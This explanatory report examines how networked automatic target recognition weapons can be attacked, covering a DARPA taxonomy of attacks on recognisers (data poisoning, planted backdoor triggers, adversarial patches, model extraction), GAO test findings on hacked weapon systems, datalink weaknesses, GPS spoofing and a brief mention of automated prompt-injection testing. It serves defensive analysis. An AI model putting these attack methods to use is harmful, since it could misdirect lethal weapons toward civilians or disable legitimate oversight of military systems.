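# Sabotage and hacking of networked weapons that recognise targets automatically

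## What are these weapons, and where could an attacker get in?

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds objects in sensor data and labels them as kinds of target, such as a tank, lorry, missile launcher or ship. Armed forces use it to analyse images from satellites, drones and radar, and increasingly run it on small computers inside drones and munitions. The recogniser is the trained model that finds and labels the objects. The platform is the aircraft, vehicle, ship or munition that carries the sensors, computers and weapon.

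*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review from China's National University of Defense Technology, credits Lincoln Laboratory, an American research centre, with proposing the first automatic target recognition system for synthetic aperture radar (SAR) in 1993. SAR builds an image from echoes gathered as the sensor moves, and it works at night and through cloud. A useful recogniser now fits on a board cheap enough to be destroyed in an attack, and the weapon that carries it is now usually part of a network. An adversary can therefore attack the model, its training data, the sensors, the radio or the supplier, and may never need to touch the weapon itself.

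### From sensor to decision

In a hypothetical example, a drone circles over farmland where a tracked armoured personnel carrier, seven metres long and three wide, stands beside a barn. The numbers are invented.

The camera records 30 frames a second. From the drone's height one pixel covers 20 centimetres of ground, so the carrier takes up a patch of about 35 by 15 pixels. The onboard computer then processes each frame: it corrects the distortion of the lens, evens out the brightness and stamps the frame with the time and the drone's position. (A radar system has more to do at this stage, because it must first form the image out of echoes.)

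The next step is detection. The software picks out 40 patches that stand out from the ground around them, then examines each more closely and rejects 34 as shadows, rocks and hedges. Zhou and colleagues call these two passes pre-screening and discrimination. Many current detectors for camera images find and label objects in a single pass.

The recogniser now labels the six remaining patches. It scores the patch by the barn 0.72 for "armoured carrier", 0.19 for "tractor" and 0.09 for "lorry". These scores are only the model's output, though people tend to read them as probabilities, and a model can give a wrong label a score of 0.95.

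One frame is weak evidence, so a tracker links detections from frame to frame into a single object. When the carrier drives behind the barn for two seconds, the tracker keeps that object on record. The software also works out where the object is, and the label can affect the result considerably. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, a drone with no depth sensor can estimate range from an object's known size and its size in the picture. If the software mistakes the seven-metre carrier for a 4.7-metre tractor, it will place it about a third too close.

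The software reports a carrier on the north side of the barn, with an average score of 0.70. In the last step of the chain, either a person or a rule in the program determines what happens next.

Somebody has to choose the score below which the software discards a detection. Suppose the drone examines 1,000 objects in a week, of which 50 are carriers and 950 are other things, such as tractors and sheds.

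| Threshold | Carriers reported | Carriers missed (false negatives) | Other objects reported as carriers (false positives) | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 47 | 3 | 95 | 33% |
| 0.60 | 41 | 9 | 19 | 68% |
| 0.80 | 28 | 22 | 2 | 93% |

Engineers call the last column precision. Recall is the share of real carriers found, which falls here from 94 to 82 to 56 per cent. No threshold setting improves both. An analyst who can discard a bad report in seconds may prefer 0.40, but a weapon that fires on its own reports needs a much stricter threshold, because each false positive means a strike on a tractor. The threshold also determines how far an attacker must lower a carrier's score to hide it. For the carrier beside the barn, the reduction must be more than 0.12 at a threshold of 0.60, while at 0.80 the software misses it without any interference.

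Recognisers perform poorly even when nobody is attacking them. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of freely available detectors on 3,316 frames of people, cars, tanks and other vehicles filmed in France and Norway. They measured average precision, which averages precision over the range of recall, and counted a hit when the predicted box overlapped the true one by at least half. The best model scored 29.3 per cent. On a stricter version of the measure, no model reached 10 per cent for small objects seen from the air, and the carrier in the example would count as small.

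Those figures need some care because none of the models had trained on the military footage, and some lost marks for drawing a box that left out a tank's gun barrel, which hardly matters to a gunner. The researchers conclude that training on military images is still essential. The US Army trains its recognisers on pictures of relevant targets from a range of environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones*. They ought to score higher, but armies seldom publish such numbers. Even good scores on a familiar test set would not prove that a recogniser works in other conditions. Zhou and colleagues report scores close to the maximum on the classic radar benchmarks, but models often do worse once the viewing angle, the target's configuration or the sensor changes.

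### Who picks the target

The same recogniser can sit inside very different weapons, and what separates them is who turns a label into a target.

In some systems the software only advises. The largest current example is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir develops for the Pentagon. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, says its inputs include drone video, satellite imagery, intelligence reports and maps. Commanders and analysts use the system to find targets and choose a response. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that the number of users has doubled from about 50,000 in January 2026. He quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, crediting Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran, or about one every four minutes. Stanley did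 not say how many of them a recogniser had found first. The US Army is building a much smaller system of this kind, in which a squad's own drone detects threats and relays them to the soldiers, according to the U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*.

Other weapons take over once a person has chosen the target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such American weapons, classes them as semi-autonomous. Their software may find, track and prioritise potential targets, time the shot and steer the weapon to its target, so long as an operator selects the individual target or specific group. This category includes "fire and forget" missiles whose seeker switches on in flight. The operator relies on tactics to make it likely that only the chosen target is in the seeker's view when it switches on,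 and a well-placed decoy can undermine this by appearing in that view too.

Current examples come mostly from Ukraine, and there is little public information about them. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a slide deck from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, uses a 2024 press report about that war to show gun turrets that software aims while a person operates them from a distance, and a drone that identifies an asset in live video and then attacks it autonomously. The turrets fit this report's subject more closely because they have a remote operator; the drone's caption doesn't specify whether anyone approved its target. TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems* reports that several cheap Ukrainian strike drones now carry AI on board, but it doesn't specify who chooses their targets either.

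The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". A loitering munition, a drone that circles while it searches, came close to meeting that definition in a demonstration in Sweden in January 2026. BAE Systems Bofors built it with recognition software from the Swedish start-up Scaleout Systems. According to Tom's Hardware, the drone located several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320.

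People still set the mission's parameters, and a pilot stood by to take over. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, stresses that the drone depended on a map a human had drawn. It still seems to be autonomous under the American definitions, because naming a type of vehicle does not count as selecting a target. The standby pilot would make it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, one that a person can stop.

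The Department of Defense allows for weapons that have both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes. In these weapons, a software setting may be all that determines whether a person or the weapon chooses the target, so anyone who can change that setting could switch the weapon from one mode to the other.

### What the network adds

Errors by a recogniser sealed inside a missile affect only that missile, but most newer designs share their detections with other systems. In a US Army experiment, the SlingWorks strike system passed targeting data between sensors and weapons, and its recogniser can cue other platforms, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. Army evaluates SlingWorks drone strike system*. Scaleout's brochure *Sovereign Edge AI* (2026) advertises a similar system for Europe that sends detections and video to command software and then to users' devices. The German company Helsing is joining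 its drone-swarm software to an existing command system so that missions need "less operators and more drones", as its co-founder told Janes. Sharing data lets a weapon strike a target its own sensors never detected, but it also means that one drone's false positive can appear as a real target on every other user's screen.

A datalink is the radio, satellite or cable connection that carries commands to the platform and returns video and target data. A distant operator can use it to redirect the weapon or call off a strike, but an attacker could jam or impersonate it.

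Updates are the least familiar addition, needed because recognisers go out of date. Andreas Hellander, who runs Scaleout, says in Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025) that without updates such systems "risk losing their relevance when they are needed most". In Scaleout's system, as TecnoAndroid describes it, drones, pilots' tablets and other devices in the field occasionally send selected updates to a computer at platoon or company level, while the more sensitive raw data stay where they are. That computer retrains the model on contributions from several sources, and the new version goes back to the front when a connection allows. Hellander hopes for several new versions within one day or one operation. A company profile hosted by SOFF, the Swedish defence industry association, lists over-the-air delivery of models, monitoring of the whole fleet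 and an audit trail across every device.

These systems do not need a constant link. In a test for the Swedish Air Force, which Tom's Hardware also covers, engineers degraded one node's connection and then cut it. The node kept recognising objects at full frame rate and continued to learn. When it reconnected, it sent its backlog in order of priority, with critical alerts ahead of model updates. Jamming did not stop the recogniser, but learning while disconnected creates a security risk, because the node comes back with changes that nobody at headquarters has reviewed.

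For advisory software, being "networked" mostly means having more users and more points where an attacker could get in. Before October 2026, only certain Marine Corps units could use Maven, and only over the military's secret-level network. Terrill reports that the new licence opens it to every command, over any network they are authorised to access. In ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, Stanley says Maven has already replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems. This consolidation is convenient for analysts, but it would also help anyone who stole an analyst's login.

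### Eight ways in

Nathaniel Bastian, the DARPA programme manager behind the slides, argues that research on attacking AI has focused too much on the model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he says that "there are more areas of vulnerability than just the model", and names the environment, the sensors, the data pipeline and the links between them. His diagram is for SABER, a programme that assembles a team to test AI-enabled military systems by attacking them. It shows eight numbered points of attack along the pipeline from the battlefield through data storage, training and packaging to the deployed recogniser. Weaknesses are labelled as cyber, electronic, physical or digital, but the diagram doesn't show who could reach them. The last column below is an inference from where each point lies.

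| Point | What the attacker does | Who could plausibly reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alters the environment so that the training data come out wrong | Anyone present where the sensors collect data |
| 2 | Manipulates the sensors directly | Someone near the weapon; the sensor's supplier |
| 3 | Corrupts the feed from sensor to data store | An outsider who has broken in; an insider |
| 4 | Enters the database and poisons the data | An outsider who has broken in; an insider; a data supplier |
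| 5 | Alters the model itself | An insider; a software supplier |
| 6 | Degrades the feed to the recogniser in use | Someone near the weapon; an outsider with access to the link |
| 7 | Probes the model to extract its workings or recreate its training data | Anyone who can put questions to it, including whoever captures one |
| 8 | Presents a backdoor trigger or an adversarial patch | Someone near the weapon, above all the people it is hunting |

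In the table's last row, a backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants by poisoning the data or the model, and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. An adversarial patch is a pattern computed to make a recogniser err, even one that nobody has tampered with. A trigger therefore works only if someone has already planted the backdoor at an earlier point in the table. A patch needs no break-in, but knowing the model helps, so attackers probe it (point 7) to learn about it.

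An outsider has no credentials and works from a distance, usually over a network. Someone near the weapon may be a soldier under its flight path, a jammer crew within radio range or a villager who picks up the wreck. Insiders already have a login. Suppliers are the hardest to count because a modern recogniser has so many. Tom's Hardware notes that the drone in a Swedish test described in February 2026 ran YOLOv8 Nano, a publicly available detector, on an Nvidia board that hobbyists can buy. An adversary can study both at leisure, which gives them far more to work with than a black-box attack, where the attacker starts with no knowledge of the target model. They still lack the full knowledge used in a white-box attack, because the developers may have retrained the detector on military images.

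Attackers also want different things. One may want to raise the weapon's false negatives until it flies past its real targets. Another may want to give it a false target, so that it is wasted on a decoy or hits something its owners would never have chosen. A third may want to control the weapon. A fourth may want to learn what the sensors have seen, or what the recogniser has learned to look for, which would tell an army which of its vehicles the enemy can identify. The same success has different effects in different weapons. A false target in Maven wastes some of an analyst's time, if the analyst notices it, while in the Swedish drone it would have drawn the explosive.

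Retraining in the field makes point 1 as easy for an attacker to reach as point 8. If a laboratory trains a model once, an attacker at point 1 has to guess where the pictures will come from. But if drones retrain on what they filmed that morning, the training data already includes the enemy's vehicles, and their crews can control how those vehicles look. The update channel also makes an attack at point 5 more dangerous, because one altered model could reach every drone that accepts the update.

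The eight routes leave out two others. In the first, an attacker seizes the command link or the flight computer. Bastian excludes conventional cyber and electronic attacks from the programme's scope unless they make the AI go wrong. That is reasonable for a project about AI, but an attacker can hijack a drone even when its recogniser is working perfectly. The second route starts after the recogniser has finished. An attacker inside the network could insert a false track into the shared picture, which would give every weapon that relies on the picture a target that no sensor had detected.

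### Hacking, sabotage and deception

People call all of these attacks "hacking", and this loose usage does harm because a defence against one kind can be useless against another.

Hacking is unauthorised access to a weapon's computers, software or communication links. The defences are the same as in computer security generally, such as encryption, proof of identity, prompt repair of known flaws and separation of networks. Sabotage is deliberate damage or alteration, usually covert, by someone with access to the weapon or its supply chain. Encryption does little against a saboteur who has the key. It helps to know who handled the data and the parts, and to be able to show that the deployed model is the one that passed its tests.

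Deception means manipulating what the sensors or receivers take in so that a working system draws the wrong conclusion, as with camouflage, decoys and adversarial patches. The attacker doesn't enter the system, so the defence has to come from a better recogniser, a second kind of sensor or a person who questions what the screen shows. The Pentagon's definition of weapon "failure" includes all three kinds of attack: cyber-attack, infiltration of the supply chain, and spoofing and decoys. But its design rules put cybersecurity and anti-tamper measures in one requirement and AI that withstands adversarial attack and spoofing in another.

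Some attacks are hard to classify. Spoofing, which replaces a signal with a false one that the receiver accepts, can be deception or hacking. A false satellite-navigation signal is deception, but most people would call it hacking if a drone obeyed a forged command. Jamming is neither, since it only drowns a signal in noise so that the receiver can't use it.

The kinds of attack also differ in the evidence they leave. An intruder may show up in a log, and anyone who compares an altered model with the approved copy will find that they don't match. A successful deception leaves only a wrong label with an ordinary confidence score. Because recognisers miss so much even without interference, the drone's owners may never learn that anyone was trying to deceive it.

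## How easily have real weapon systems been hacked in tests?

In the best-documented American tests of weapon security, the logs often recorded the break-in, but nobody read them. Most of the detail comes from *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. The Senate Armed Services Committee had asked GAO to look at the weapons then in development, on which the Pentagon planned to spend about $1.66 trillion.

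### What the auditors read

The auditors read reports by military test teams that had attacked selected weapons between 2012 and 2017, but did no hacking themselves. The reports covered at least one programme from each service and a mix of aircraft, ships and communication systems. The auditors also interviewed the Pentagon's testers, outside experts and officials at nine programme offices, which manage the development and purchase of particular weapons. GAO chose the nine to cover every service and to include weapons with many connections to others. A sample chosen this way can illustrate a problem but can't show how common it is across all American weapons.

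GAO doesn't name the weapons or offices involved because the Pentagon classifies the flaws of specific systems. For the same reason, it left some examples deliberately vague and used fictitious weapons in its diagrams. The Pentagon also reviewed the text before its release. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a given case involved a fighter aircraft or a radio, or whether the makers fixed the flaw before the weapon entered service.

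### An hour to get in, a day to take over

Nearly all the major programmes that went through operational testing in those years had mission-critical flaws, which an adversary could use to stop the weapon doing its job. Operational tests come late in development and help decide whether a weapon is ready for use.

A two-person test team got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A Pentagon test official told GAO that such timings are a poor measure of security, because a determined attacker can spend months on an attack and won't care whether guessing a password takes hours or days.

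Several weapons contained commercial or open-source software whose default password had never been changed, so the testers looked it up on the internet. Another system restricted each user to certain functions but sent its internal messages unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's name and password in them, log in and escape the restrictions. In some cases a simple scan, one of the first things most attackers would try, shut down parts of the system. One team had to stop its test for safety reasons after scanning.

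Once inside, one team took over the operators' terminals. The testers could see what the operators saw, manipulate the system and watch how people reacted when it stopped working properly. Another team made a joke message pop up on users' screens, telling them to insert two quarters to continue. Other teams copied, changed or deleted data, and one downloaded 100 gigabytes.

Operators rarely noticed the testers. One test team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed though it made no effort to hide. When testers rebooted a system to imitate an attack, its operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal. Another system's intrusion alarm detected the testers, but it was always red, so people had stopped paying attention. In several tests, the logs recorded the intrusion, but operators never reviewed them. Operators who did spot the testers and tried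 to shut them out didn't always succeed, and one crew needed outside help to restore its weapon.

Programme offices already knew about many of these flaws. One test team found that the office had corrected only one of 20 flaws from an earlier assessment, and used the remaining ones to take control of the system. Officials said they had identified a solution but had not put it in place, which they blamed on a contractor error.

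Some systems did better, including one that kept out remote attackers but failed against insiders and "near-siders", people who can physically reach a system without permission to use it. GAO gives the example of a visitor touring a warship.

### Why weapons share the flaws of office computers

Weapons run on much of the same technology as office computers. Many use commercial and open-source software and inherit its flaws. Misconfigured firewalls and bad passwords can also leave them open to attack.

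Data can enter a weapon that has no direct internet connection, through its radio and radar receivers and through the USB sticks and discs that crews use for maintenance or updates. Several programme officials still thought their weapons were safer because they typically lacked such a connection. Ships are also vulnerable through the industrial control systems that run their engines and fire suppression. Engineers originally designed many of these systems for trusted surroundings, without security controls, and Pentagon officials told GAO that programme offices may not know which ones their weapons contain.

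Security flaws are much harder to fix in weapons than in office computers, because a faulty update to a missile could be catastrophic and engineers have to test each one thoroughly. One programme was supposed to install security updates within 21 days of release, yet testing one fully could take months. Some deployed weapons can receive updates only at particular locations. Until they are updated, weapons operate with known flaws, which attackers can use the public announcement of the update to find. Sending updates over the air, as Scaleout does for recognisers, could shorten the wait.

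The Pentagon paid little attention to the cybersecurity of its weapons until about 2014. Many weapons began development without a high-level cybersecurity requirement, and some programme offices then used this as a reason to try to avoid security tests. GAO concluded that the Pentagon probably has "an entire generation of systems" designed without adequately considering security.

Those older weapons endanger newer ones. An attacker who can't break into a well-protected drone directly may be able to break into an old logistics or command system on the same network and reach the drone from there. Cutting the connection doesn't fully solve the problem, because a new weapon may still need the old system for navigation or orders. Secrecy makes the danger harder to manage. Officials responsible for one heavily connected weapon said it was only as secure as its weakest link, but classification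 rules kept them from learning the flaws of the systems it connected to.

### Were the tests fair?

Some programme officials dismissed the results as unrealistic. They complained that testers were given more information and access than an enemy would have, and that a test was hardly realistic if the programme office had to point out its own problem areas.

The test organisations and the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, rejected this, replying that real attackers don't have a tester's deadline or budget and that the extra access stands in for what a capable enemy would discover over months of preparation. GAO found that the tests were, if anything, too limited. Most lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with its system. One team couldn't attack a contractor's corporate network that the weapon used, and another couldn't go through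 classified networks. The test reports mostly described attackers of low to moderate skill, and none of the tests covered counterfeit parts. With so little time, testers looked for the easiest way in and left other flaws undiscovered.

The officials' complaint is fair when applied to the one-hour figure, because GAO doesn't say what the two testers knew or where they started. The figure therefore doesn't show how long an outsider abroad would need. But the complaint doesn't excuse an unread log or a default password, still less 19 flaws that the programme office already knew about. Some of the officials who told the auditors that their systems were secure had never had them tested. They cited the security controls they had installed, but testers routinely defeated controls of that kind.

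### The record since 2018

The later evidence comes mostly from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). DOT&E reported some progress in the 2018 fiscal year, which ended that September. Red teams, the authorised groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses, more often struggled to break into networks and keep their access. But operational tests were still uncovering mission-critical flaws, and DOT&E estimated that defences were not improving faster than attackers' abilities. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments* (2019), which drew on more than 60 operational test events and nearly 40 other assessments, described a widening gap between the Pentagon's red teams and the hackers of hostile states. If the red teams are falling behind, a weapon that passes their tests may still be vulnerable to those hackers.

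In fiscal 2022 the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, wrote that years of assessments had supported the assumption that adversaries had already breached the Pentagon's networks. A year later it reported that relatively simple cyberattacks delivered by radio had critically disrupted missions. Such an attack requires a receiver on the weapon's side but no internet connection.

The newest figures look better. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), six of the 12 systems assessed for survivability that year were survivable, two were partly survivable and four were not. Over the previous nine years, 40 of 132 systems (30 per cent) were survivable. Survivability also covers physical threats such as missiles, but the office attributes the 2025 failures mainly to cyber flaws.

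Twelve systems are too few to establish a trend. Even if the true pass rate had stayed at 30 per cent, six or more of the 12 would pass by chance about one year in eight. The mix of weapons also changes from year to year. The tests still have gaps, since some networks and subsystems were off-limits to the testers.

The testers may now be less able to find flaws. *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) describes the previous annual report as saying that they lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise for AI, cyber and electronic warfare. Legis1 summarises a GAO audit from June 2026, which found that staff cuts had limited DOT&E's capacity to oversee testing across the 173 programmes on its list. If fewer flaws are reported, the reason could therefore be better weapons or fewer people looking for flaws.

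All these findings are American, and they are public partly because US law requires the test director to report to Congress every year. They include no failure rate for Russian, Chinese or European weapons. Still, the causes that GAO identified, such as borrowed software, old equipment on shared networks and slow repairs, are not unique to the United States.

### The Army's memo on its battlefield network

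The most detailed recent case concerns the US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a network that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. It could therefore carry a target recogniser's reports to people who never see the original image. The weapons maker Anduril won a $100 million contract to build the prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies.

On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, a senior technology official in the office of the Army's chief information officer, signed a memo about an early prototype of NGC2, a battlefield communication system from Anduril and Palantir. Chiulli found critical deficiencies in the prototype's basic security controls (Pomerleau, *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*). The memo's overall rating was "very high risk" (Stone, 2025, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield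 communication system very high risk*) because of the "likelihood of an adversary gaining persistent undetectable access" (Reuters, *Battlefield Systems by Palantir, Anduril Panned by Army*).

Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype 'Very High Risk'* lists three main gaps. Any authorised user had unrestricted access to data, the system kept no log of what users did, and several applications from outside suppliers had severe flaws. These are missing safeguards rather than a successful break-in, but the lack of logs would have made a break-in hard to investigate. The operators in GAO's cases at least had logs they could have read. If somebody with a stolen login had altered target data on the NGC2 prototype, there would have been no record of who did it.

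Anduril replied that the memo described an outdated version and that the issues had been dealt with. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform, which may well be true, because that statement doesn't cover the other suppliers' applications. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said the memo was part of a process for sorting and reducing such risks. According to Particle.news, he also said that most of the problems had taken days or weeks to resolve and that one application still needed work.

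Early prototypes often have gaps, and a security review is meant to find them before wider use. But the assurances come from the buyer and the sellers. Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025) also quotes a complaint that such concerns belonged in a discussion, not a memo. A discussion might have led to fixes just as quickly, but it would have left no document to check them against.

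The project has since grown. In March 2026 soldiers used Anduril's Lattice software to feed aerial surveillance into the Army's new command systems, and in June the Army chose Anduril, with Palantir, to provide the network's common data layer, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) describes a platform with more than 40 applications from over 60 suppliers. Army leaders told Axios that security had shaped the platform from the beginning and that they had excluded suppliers who fell short. The Army may now exclude such suppliers, but the prototype kept no record of its users' activity, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that security shaped the platform from the beginning.

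### When software looks for the flaws

GAO's testers had days to find a way in, while a hostile state may have years. AI systems that find software flaws could reduce that difference by letting testers search more of a weapon in the same time, but they would also reduce the time and skill attackers need.

Both sides can search the commercial and open-source components for flaws, because anyone can obtain a copy. The owner has an advantage in searching the weapon's own code until an enemy steals that code or recovers it from a captured weapon.

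Defenders were often held back by slow repairs rather than by a failure to find flaws. An office that repaired only one of 20 known flaws wouldn't be much safer if it knew of 200. If an AI system finds the same flaw for both sides on the same day, the attacker can start work on it at once, while the defender may need months to test the repair. Faster discovery therefore favours the attacker unless repairs speed up too. This is an inference from the delays that GAO recorded in 2018, not a measured result.

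The U.S. Army has begun to automate some of its own testing. Its *CECOM ASIC hosts Summer 2026 System Security Engineering Forum* describes ARGUS, an automated attacker that runs more than 1,000 tests on AI systems. It looks for weaknesses such as prompt injection, in which text slipped into a model's input overrides its instructions. The figure counts attempts, not flaws found, so it doesn't show whether defenses are improving. Prompt injection also mainly affects software that handles language, so finding it would do little to protect a drone's flight computer.

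### From the weapon to its recogniser

GAO's examples involve passwords, terminals and networks, and none includes an attempt to change what a weapon recognises. An intruder with administrator's rights on the right computer could perhaps replace the recognition model or raise its detection threshold until it missed most targets. The break-ins don't show whether the weapon would still behave normally enough for the change to escape notice.

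An attacker who controls the operator's terminal could also make it show a false label even when the recogniser's label is correct. Tests of the recogniser alone would miss this attack.

The most relevant test results are classified. The US Navy's LRASM, an anti-ship missile, uses its own sensors to locate a target after launch. In May 2025 the Navy had specialists look for ways to break into the missile's systems, and it planned a second test for the last three months of the year, in which testers would act as the enemy. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, is reporting its evaluation of the missile in a classified document. Its first assessment of how well the MQ-4C Triton, a large naval surveillance drone, would withstand cyberattack is also classified. The Navy continued to field new versions of the Triton during fiscal 2025 without operational testing.

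## Can an attacker seize the control link or feed the sensors false signals?

Both armies in Ukraine routinely jam each other's drones, and some crews bring drones down by sending them false commands. There is much less public evidence of anyone taking lasting control of an enemy's weapon. These attacks reach the weapon through its antennas, so the attacker needs none of the passwords and terminals that GAO's test teams targeted.

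### What an attacker can do to a datalink

An attacker within range of a radio link can listen to it, jam it, replay messages or send new commands. Listening may give the attacker the drone's video, and the direction of a transmission can reveal the operator's location. Jamming cuts the operator off. In a replay, the attacker records a genuine message and sends it again later, which can work even if the attacker doesn't understand the message. To send new commands, the attacker must also know how the link formats its messages.

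Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. On its own, it doesn't prove who sent a message or when, so it can't be relied on to keep out false commands. An attacker can record an encrypted command and send it again, and it will still be correctly encrypted. With some ciphers, an attacker can also change part of an encrypted message without being able to read it, which changes the decoded command.

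Authentication lets the receiver detect forged or altered messages. The sender uses a secret key to compute a short tag from each message, and the receiver rejects any message whose tag doesn't match. The tag also has to cover a counter or the time, because otherwise an attacker could record a valid message and send it again.

| Attack | Encryption alone | Encryption plus authentication with a counter |
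|---|---|---|
| Listening | Hides the content but not the transmitter's location | The same |
| Jamming | No protection | No protection |
| Replay | No reliable protection | Stops it |
| Forged or altered commands | No reliable protection | Stops them unless the attacker has the key |

The last cell matters because keys get stolen. An attacker who controlled an operator's terminal, as one of GAO's test teams did, might be able to send commands with valid tags.

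The best-established case of interception comes from Iraq, where US forces captured a Shiite militant in December 2008 whose laptop held video from American drones. IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software* reports that the problem surfaced again the following July. The militants could intercept the video because the drones sent it over an unprotected link. They used SkyGrabber, a cheap program written to capture other people's internet downloads.

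A senior defence official quoted in Lawrence Journal-World's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy video feeds* said there was no evidence that the militants had jammed the drones or taken control of them. That is plausible, since a receiver that picks up video can't transmit commands. But the video alone could show the militants which buildings and roads the Americans were watching. The Pentagon said it had fixed the flaw. According to AFP's *US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents* (2009), the flaw had lasted so long because adding encryption to a decade-old system meant upgrading several of the components that linked the drones to ground control.

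Video is still exposed, and Schwennesen's *Eyewitness to war* calls this an acute vulnerability for both sides in Ukraine because nearly all pilots of small attack drones steer by the picture. Mint's *The silent electronic battleground shaping the future of warfare* reports that one Ukrainian manufacturer of jammers intercepts the video of Russian drones to confirm that its equipment has stopped them.

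### How a false position passes the receiver's checks

A drone with a secure datalink can still be lost if it doesn't know where it is. Most get their position from satellite navigation, of which GPS is the American system. Each satellite broadcasts the time and its own location. The receiver measures how long each signal took to arrive and multiplies by the speed of light to get a distance. Its own clock is cheap and slightly wrong, which adds the same error to every measurement:

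measured distance = true distance + (speed of light × clock error)

A clock error of one microsecond adds about 300 metres to each measured distance. The receiver therefore has four unknowns, three for its position and one for its clock, and needs at least four satellites to solve for them.

With eight satellites in view, the receiver has eight equations and only four unknowns, so it can use the surplus as a check. It calculates the position that best fits the measurements, then compares each measured distance with the distance expected from that position. If the measured distance to one satellite is wrong by 500 metres, it won't fit the rest, and the receiver can discard it.

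This check only tests whether the signals are consistent, so it fails against an attacker who falsifies all eight together. The attacker picks a false position and sends the signals that a receiver there would pick up. The eight measurements then agree almost perfectly, and the receiver finds nothing to discard. Sending them all from one transmitter doesn't expose the attack, because the extra delay is the same for each signal and the receiver treats it as clock error.

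Receivers can check for other signs of spoofing, such as unusually strong signals or a brief loss of lock. *Drones in Distress* (2019) distinguishes overt spoofing, which may trigger these checks, from covert spoofing, which avoids some of them but requires the attacker to track the drone accurately. Military GPS signals are much harder to imitate because an attacker can't generate their encrypted codes without the key.

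### A correct label in the wrong place

Suppose an operator allows a loitering munition to attack lorries inside a square 600 metres wide. Army supply lorries are parked inside the square, 300 metres from its western edge. Civilian lorries are parked at a grain depot 200 metres beyond its eastern edge. The distances are invented, and the recogniser makes no errors. It finds every lorry and labels it "lorry", whether it is military or civilian.

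A drone places an object on the map by measuring the object's distance and direction and adding these to the drone's own position. If spoofing shifts the drone's computed position 500 metres west, the drone also maps every object it detects 500 metres too far west.

| Object | True distance from the western edge | Distance the drone computes | What the software decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army lorries | 300 m east | 200 m west | Outside the square: ignore |
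| Grain lorries | 800 m east | 300 m east | Inside the square: attack |

The munition flies past the supply lorries and hits a lorry at the grain depot. A higher confidence threshold wouldn't have prevented this, because the munition correctly identified its target as a lorry. Its log would record a permitted strike on a permitted kind of target.

The area the drone actually searches overlaps the permitted square by only 100 metres, or one-sixth of the square's width. If the square were five kilometres wide, the same error would still leave an overlap of nine-tenths of its width. A small permitted area is supposed to protect civilians, but it also makes the weapon more dependent on accurate positioning.

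An operator who selects a lorry in the live picture avoids part of this problem, because the weapon can then steer by the image. But if the drone passes the lorry's coordinates to other weapons, they will all aim 500 metres too far west.

### The test in New Mexico

The clearest public demonstration took place on 19 June 2012 at White Sands Missile Range, where a University of Texas team tested its spoofing equipment at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the target as a small helicopter drone of the kind police forces use. The drone weighed about ten pounds, belonged to the university and was unmodified.

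The drone hovered about 60 feet above the ground while the team transmitted false civilian GPS signals from a hilltop 620 metres away. Its receiver locked onto them at once. When the receiver showed movement that wasn't happening, the flight controller moved the drone the opposite way to compensate. In the last three demonstrations, the false signals indicated that the drone was climbing, so it descended sharply. A safety pilot was there to keep it from drifting out of control.

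The drone had an altimeter and did not use GPS height readings. But its software also used the vertical speed from GPS to estimate height, so the false signals still affected the estimate. Adding a second sensor therefore does not guarantee safety if the software still uses data from the first.

In this test and others in Texas, the team briefly controlled a drone in three dimensions. Shepard and colleagues say that crashing a drone this way isn't difficult, but steering it precisely is, because the attacker has to know its true position to within metres at every moment and predict how its autopilot will react. At a congressional hearing a month later, Humphreys said that an attacker could hijack a drone "from miles away", FlightGlobal reported. The White Sands test had shown this only from considerably closer.

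He also told Congress that the average hacker couldn't build such a spoofer from scratch, but that new tools were putting spoofers "within reach of ordinary malefactors" (Humphreys (2012), in *Taking It to the House*). Spoofing has since interfered with the missions of US Customs and Border Protection drones near the Mexican border, according to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026).

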